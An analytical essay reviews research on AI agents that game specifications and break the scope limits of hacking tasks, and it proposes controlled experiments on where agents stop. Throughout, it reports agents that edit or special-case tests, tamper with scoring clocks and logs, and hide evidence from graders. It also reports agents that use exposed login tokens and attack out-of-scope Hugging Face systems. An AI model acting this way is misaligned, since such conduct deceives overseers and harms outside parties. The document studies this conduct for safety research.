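*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes agents trained to gain administrator control of Linux machines. Reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that succeeded within 20 rounds of actions from 76 percent to between 88 and 90 percent at the best points in training. Success on unfamiliar machines later fell while success in training stayed high, which suggests that the agents had become too dependent on the training scenarios. Agents rewarded for speed often tried familiar exploits before looking for evidence that those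 exploits would work.

These agents seem to have learned specific tricks as well as a general skill. The tricks are weak evidence against the idea that hacking practice creates a broad habit, but we can't tell from a higher success rate at authorised break-ins whether an agent has become less willing to stay within the authorised scope.

A direct test would divide copies of one model into three groups. Two groups would train on the same authorised break-ins, with the same scope stated in the prompt. In the first, the scorer would be secure and any out-of-scope action would forfeit the reward. In the second, stolen flags would earn full marks. The third group would practise ordinary programming for the same length of time. The researchers would then give all three groups new tasks, some unrelated to hacking, that included a forbidden shortcut. Every agent would need to be demonstrably able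 to use the shortcut, so that a difference in skill would not be mistaken for a difference in restraint.

If the group with the secure scorer took more shortcuts than the programming group, agents would be learning to get around their limits from authorised hacking itself. If only the group rewarded for stolen flags took more shortcuts, developers could keep training agents to hack and focus on what their scorers reward.

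## Does specification gaming research predict where agents draw the line?

Specification gaming research predicts that hacking agents will break some of their limits, and it partly predicts what makes them do so more often. It is much less useful for predicting which limits a given agent will keep. Operators need that prediction most, because a client wants to know whether the agent will stay out of the client's suppliers' systems.

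Almost any theory of specification gaming predicts that violations will occur, so finding them doesn't favour one theory over another. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding, and every frontier model gamed its instructions in most of the settings. In one, a customer service bot had to send each customer a link for rating its work, and some models left the link out more often when the customer was angry. AISI likewise found attempted cheating in every model it examined on its hacking tasks.

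Predictions about frequency are more informative because they can fail. Researchers have studied five such predictions: hard or impossible tasks increase gaming, more capable models game more, prohibitions reduce gaming without ending it, recognising a violation does not stop an agent from committing it, and agents avoid what they expect someone to check.

### Hard tasks and impossible tasks

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, asked models to beat a powerful chess engine and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often hacked the game without encouragement, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

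The older models' behaviour fits the prediction, since they cheated once they were told that normal play wouldn't win. However, they could reasonably have taken this as a hint that the operator might want them to try something else.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took programming tasks that come with automatic tests and, without telling the agents, altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the instructions imply that the answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told agents to put the instructions first, so any agent that passed the tests must have cheated.

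ImpossibleBench has two suites of coding tasks, 103 short algorithm problems and 349 repairs to real software. Each task has one version in which a test expects a wrong value and another in which two tests contradict each other. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the software repairs with a wrong value and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. On the short problems with a wrong value, it cheated 2.9 percent of the time. All of these tasks were impossible to pass honestly, so impossibility alone can't explain the difference in rates.

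Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a repair when the original version was easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need time to understand complicated code even just to find a shortcut.

*ImpossibleBench* measures how often agents cheat when they cannot succeed honestly. It cannot show how much the impossibility increases cheating, because it has no matching set of solvable tasks with equally reliable cheating counts. The closest it came to a controlled increase in pressure was letting agents resubmit after a failure, which raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory repairs from 33 to 38 percent. Part of this modest increase may come from agents having more chances to find a cheat that works.

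The hacking evidence is consistent with specification gaming research on impossible tasks but not on hard ones. Tasks that no model had ever solved dominated the message board in OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, and AISI's most striking case of cheating also began with an impossible task. But OpenAI reports that agents could be more likely to join the board and the attack when their task was harder, whereas Zhong and colleagues found less cheating on harder tasks.

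The amount of time available may explain the difference. Agents in *ImpossibleBench* had at most 50 turns, and the tests they could tamper with were next to their work. A hard task used up turns they would have needed for cheating. Some ExploitGym agents worked for days and had to search for a long time to find ways to cheat, so a hard task gave them a reason to keep searching. If this is right, harder tasks will increase gaming mainly in agents that have a lot of time, which are the agents operators use for serious intrusion work.

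### More capable models

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) is the best-known support for the idea that capability increases specification gaming. In it, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained reinforcement learning agents on flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability, for example with larger networks or more training. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the real goal, and sometimes the change was abrupt. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, a larger network learned to stop cars from merging onto the motorway, so the cars already on it moved quickly while the others waited.

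These agents had no aim except the flawed reward, so extra skill could only make them better at pursuing it. A language model starts an intrusion task with habits from extensive earlier training, some of it meant to discourage cheating, and reads the operator's limits in a prompt. There is no strong reason to expect the same relationship between skill and specification gaming.

Results for language models are mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. On average, it rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

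That increase reflects greater skill as well as a greater inclination to game, since some of the models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to game them before the training. The researchers also could not tell whether the training had taught the models specific exploits or a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits.

AISI found no clear trend in attempted cheating on hacking tasks as capability increased. In ScopeBench, the best hacker stayed in scope about twice as often as the second best. These results give little support to the simple prediction that more capable agents break limits more often.

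*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford course project by Ho with only eight runs, appears to disagree. Ho gave four models written rules of engagement and 30 minutes in each of two simulated client systems. The two models that found the most flaws, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, also exposed the most private data or caused the most disruption. The other two exposed nothing, but this isn't evidence of restraint, because neither found more than one of the known flaws in either system.

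Capability may predict the severity of violations better than their frequency. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its rate stays the same, because stronger models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. The July incidents are consistent with this, since a weaker agent equally willing to attack Hugging Face would probably have failed.

### What a prohibition changes

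Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which told agents in capital letters not to modify the tests. The loosest also told agents to pass every test. The strictest told them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the instructions, and not to adapt their code to that test. The results below are for tasks with tests that contradict the instructions.

| Model and suite | Looser prompt | Strict prompt |
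|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| o3, short problems | over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, software repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, software repairs | 55% | 50% |

GPT-5's cheating fell by a factor of 92 on the short problems but by less than a fifth on the repairs. The suites differed in more than subject matter, since agents had several tools for the repairs and none for the short problems. Still, a prompt that nearly eliminates cheating on one kind of task may do little on another.

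*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes cheating that METR saw in its 2025 tests. In one example, a model tampered with the clock that a scoring program used to time the model's work. On one task, o3 often kept cheating even when the prompt asked it not to.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It tested the effect of the harness and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. By comparison, OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt of a public product instead of the lighter, more generic system prompts used to evaluate research models.

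The product's instructions, which encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm, may have caused this fall, but the harness changed too. A harness can affect which tools an agent has, how it observes its environment and when it stops to ask. OpenAI could separate these effects by testing all four combinations of old and new harness with old and new prompt. Its technical report is also inconsistent about the harness, naming ChatGPT's in one passage and that of Codex, the company's coding product, in another.

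OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and reports only a ratio. A hundredfold fall from 50 percent would leave one run in 200, while the same fall from 5 percent would leave one in 2,000. Either rate could matter to an operator who launches tens of thousands of agents, especially if one agent can share what it finds with the rest. GPT-5's results in *ImpossibleBench* are also a reason for caution, because a fall of almost the same size nearly disappeared on a different set of tasks.

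The Dreadnode experiment and AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra support the basic prediction. In both, clearer rules sharply reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The main exception is Gemini 3 Flash, which cheated more under a short rule than with no rule.

Giving agents an honest alternative to cheating may matter as much as forbidding it. Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for human attention, which ended the run. On the contradictory repairs, where the agents already had a strict prompt, this option cut GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 responded much less. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found a similar division between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. ScopeBench, the Dreadnode study and AISI's simulation varied the rules but not whether agents had such an option, so an operator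 has little evidence about how much it would help on an intrusion task.

### Recognising a violation

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes two ways that extra reasoning could affect specification gaming. It might give a model that exploits loopholes on impulse a chance to reconsider, or it might make gaming more common because the model finds exploits by reasoning.

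The second possibility fits the results slightly better. All six models in the comparison gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, though the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. But every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level, so a little reasoning may have reduced their gaming, but more did not reduce it further.

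AISI and Wijk et al. both found that agents can name a limit in their reasoning and cross it anyway. Noticing a limit may still stop some agents, and AISI's examples include models that thought about cheating and then refrained. Suppose 100 agents notice a limit, 80 stop and 20 go on. An investigator who reads only the records of attacks will see only the 20 and could wrongly conclude that noticing the limit has no effect. The Hugging Face records have this problem because they cover only agents that had contact with the message board. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare violation rates between agents that noticed a limit and agents that didn't, including runs without a violation.

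They would also need to decide what counts as noticing. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make database software stop relying on outdated setting names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent gave it priority and described this as backward compatibility, a normal reason for keeping old features. The language model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task, because the written reasoning would look the same in either case.

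### What agents expect someone to check

In the data-entry setting of *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, an agent had to complete several small tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. A scoring program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. In a published example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the scoring program and made up a summary in the format that would pass.

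Specification gaming research should predict that the agent finds out what the scorer checks and treats the other requirements loosely. The check was also so weak that the agent had no reason to attack it.

At first, the ExploitGym agents behaved as expected. They held back flags they could calculate because they wrongly believed a scorer would examine how they had obtained them. This belief prevented the easiest form of cheating. Wijk and colleagues report that agents warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag for their own task, so that it would not appear in their records.

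But the agents also tampered with the records that were supposed to serve as a check. Wijk and colleagues report that about 7 percent of the records they evaluated contained some successful falsification, in which the command shown was not the one the agent had actually run. All of the falsification they saw was small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw.

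The prediction therefore explains only part of what happened. The agents tried to fool automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. They may have respected human oversight more, or they may have thought that only a program would decide their score. Operators would need to know which explanation is right before relying on human review as a deterrent.

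*ImpossibleBench* suggests that removing access is more dependable than a check. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, cheating fell almost to zero, though the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance but left other methods of cheating open. This restriction worked best against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests.

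### Agents that nobody asked to hack

Most of the hacking evidence comes from agents that had permission to attack something. They may break limits because an intrusion task makes every obstacle look like a target. Researchers could test this by giving agents an ordinary task that they can finish only by exploiting a security flaw.

Truffle Security's *LLM Safety Tests* describes tests with this design. The company, which makes security software, built 30 mock corporate websites and put a flaw in how each one handled database queries. Each site had a hidden article that an agent could retrieve only by exploiting the flaw. The agent received a request to find the article, with no mention of hacking. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Contra's *Protect Your Website*, agents discovered and exploited the flaws when the legitimate path was broken.

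A real case of the same kind occurred in OpenAI's training runs. On 8 May 2026, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored online, but it had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to reach the documents by exploiting the internal software store, and failed. On 13 May, another agent, which did have internet access, was missing a file of protein data and used someone else's exposed Hugging Face login token to look for the file.

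An agent can therefore start hacking without a licence to do so. These cases don't show whether a licence makes violations more common, because the models, tasks and prompts all differ from those in the hacking studies. A licence might increase violations by making exploits seem normal. But it usually comes with a statement of scope, which could make a licensed agent more careful than one looking for an article, whose operator didn't think to forbid breaking into the website.

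### How the predictions fared

The verdicts in this table concern hacking tasks, not specification gaming in general.

| Prediction | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hard or impossible tasks raise gaming | Mixed | Impossible tasks preceded several of the worst cases, but the effect of difficulty seems to depend on how long agents can work |
| More capable models game more | Unsupported | AISI found no clear trend, and the best hacker in ScopeBench was not the worst offender |
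| Prohibitions reduce gaming without ending it | Supported | Rules reduced violations in several studies, with Gemini 3 Flash as an exception |
| Recognising a violation does not prevent it | Supported | Agents in several tests and incidents named the limit and crossed it, though some stopped |
| Agents avoid what they expect someone to check | Mixed | The ExploitGym agents avoided submitting calculated flags but attacked the supposed check |

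The two supported predictions are also the easiest to satisfy. Each holds if any violations remain, so only a perfect prohibition or perfectly obedient agents would refute them.

### Pressure and location

Nearly all of this research is about pressure, meaning anything that makes a forbidden route more tempting or the permitted one less promising. Researchers remove the honest solution, allow more time or change the penalty, then count how often agents cheat. Because each experiment usually offers one main kind of cheating, it can show when agents will cheat in that way, but not whether they would have respected a different limit under the same pressure.

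A simple statistical model makes the problem clearer. Let $P_{m\ell}$ be the probability that model $m$ crosses limit $\ell$:

$$\log\frac{P_{m\ell}}{1-P_{m\ell}} = a_m + b_m x - h_{m\ell}$$

Here $x$ is the amount of pressure, $b_m$ is how strongly the model responds to it, $a_m$ is the model's general willingness to break rules, and $h_{m\ell}$ is how firmly it keeps to this particular limit. An experiment that varies pressure around a single limit can estimate $b_m$ but cannot separate $a_m$ from $h_{m\ell}$, because only the difference between them affects the result.

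If one model has $a = 2$ and $h = 3$, and another has $a = 0$ and $h = 1$, then with $x = 0$ both cross the limit 27 percent of the time. When the limit is one that neither model holds at all ($h = 0$ for both), the first crosses it 88 percent of the time and the second 50 percent. An operator who had seen only the original test would have no reason to prefer the second model.

Real models seem to differ in this way. On the contradictory software repairs in *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated at similar rates under the strict prompt, 54 and 50 percent. But the Claude models did more than 79 percent of their cheating by editing the tests, the only thing that every prompt prohibited in capital letters. GPT-5 and o3 divided theirs among four methods: editing the tests, writing special cases for them, changing when two values counted as equal, and making the code behave differently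 each time a test called it.

Opportunity also affected which method the models used. When a single test value was wrong, OpenAI's models mostly wrote a special case for it, an easy way to produce one wrong answer. Contradictory tests require two different results from the same code, so a simple special case often won't satisfy them. Which limit an agent breaks may therefore depend on which shortcut works rather than on how seriously it takes each limit.

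The effect of prohibitions varied by setting too. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, telling models not to log invalid sales reduced that behaviour almost to zero, but telling them not to tailor code to particular tests had a much smaller effect. Perhaps the models treat false sales records as more serious, or perhaps their training had rewarded them for passing tests. The settings differ in too many ways to tell whether either explanation is right.

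Ho comes closest to studying location in a penetration test. The two simulated systems were a business website with private customer data and the controls for a water-treatment plant. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini kept both systems running at every check, but its requests to the website exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats. Claude Haiku exposed records 4,659 times. It also made an unsafe change at the water plant, which passed only 17 percent of its checks during that run. Both models had permission to attack these machines, so checking their targets against a list of permitted addresses would not have flagged either one.

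Ho estimated that 75 percent of the variation in overall safety scores came from differences between models and 22 percent from interactions between models and scenarios. The second figure bears on where agents draw the line, because it reflects models that are safe in some scenarios and unsafe in others. But each model attempted each scenario only once, so that figure also includes chance variation.

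### An experiment on location

Testing location properly would require giving the same agents different limits under equal pressure. Each agent could receive the same basic task, such as retrieving a flag from a simulated company network, with a permitted route that the researchers had confirmed it could sometimes complete. The network would also contain one forbidden shortcut. Four features of that shortcut would vary independently:

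| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machine | The operator | An outside supplier |
| Method | Exploiting a flaw | Logging in with a password found during the test |
| Harm | Reading a file | Interrupting a service that people use |
| Wording of the limit | The prompt prohibits the shortcut by name | The prompt lists only what is permitted |

This gives 16 combinations. The permitted route would be identical in all of them, so its difficulty could not explain any difference in violations. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with the permitted route removed from all 16 and the same credit available for an honest report of failure. The second set would measure the effect of pressure, and comparing the two sets would show whether agents break some limits sooner than others.

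The shortcuts would also have to be equally useful. Otherwise, agents might seem to respect a supplier's machine when it was merely harder to enter. Researchers could permit a control group to use the shortcut in each version. If these agents succeeded more often with the password than with the flaw, the researchers would adjust the network until the rates matched. The control group would also show how often agents choose the shortcut when nothing forbids it, which matters because the few limits that held at Hugging Face mostly concerned actions the agents hardly needed. Researchers could give another group an ordinary office task on the same network, without mentioning hacking, to measure the effect of the licence.

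An AI company or a government institute could afford the experiment. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference between violation rates of 10 and 20 percent takes about 200 runs in each group. Each run in this design tests all four features, so 400 runs of one model, or 25 per combination, would be enough to estimate each feature's average effect. Testing whether two features interact, for example whether written prohibitions matter more when the owner is an outsider, would take about four times as many. Repeated runs on one network resemble each other, so the researchers would need still more runs and should build several networks for each combination.

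Ownership would be the hardest feature to test, since no responsible researcher would put a real supplier's machine within the agent's reach. The agent would have to believe that a fictional supplier was real, and current models often suspect they are in a simulation. Researchers could record the suspicions each agent states and report results with and without those runs, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* warns that models may suspect a test without writing it down. The other three features depend less on the agent's belief that outsiders exist, though an agent that doubts the network is real may also take the harm less seriously.

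If harm had a large effect and ownership almost none, operators could not rely on an agent to respect a boundary just because someone else owns what lies beyond it. That result would fit the agents at Hugging Face, at least one of which copied private data but refused to shut down the company's machines. If wording had the largest effect, clearer instructions would be more useful than further study of agents' motives. The ranking of these factors might also differ between models, as the methods of cheating did in *ImpossibleBench*. Operators would then have to test each new model against the limits that matter to them, because no general theory could predict where an agent will stop.
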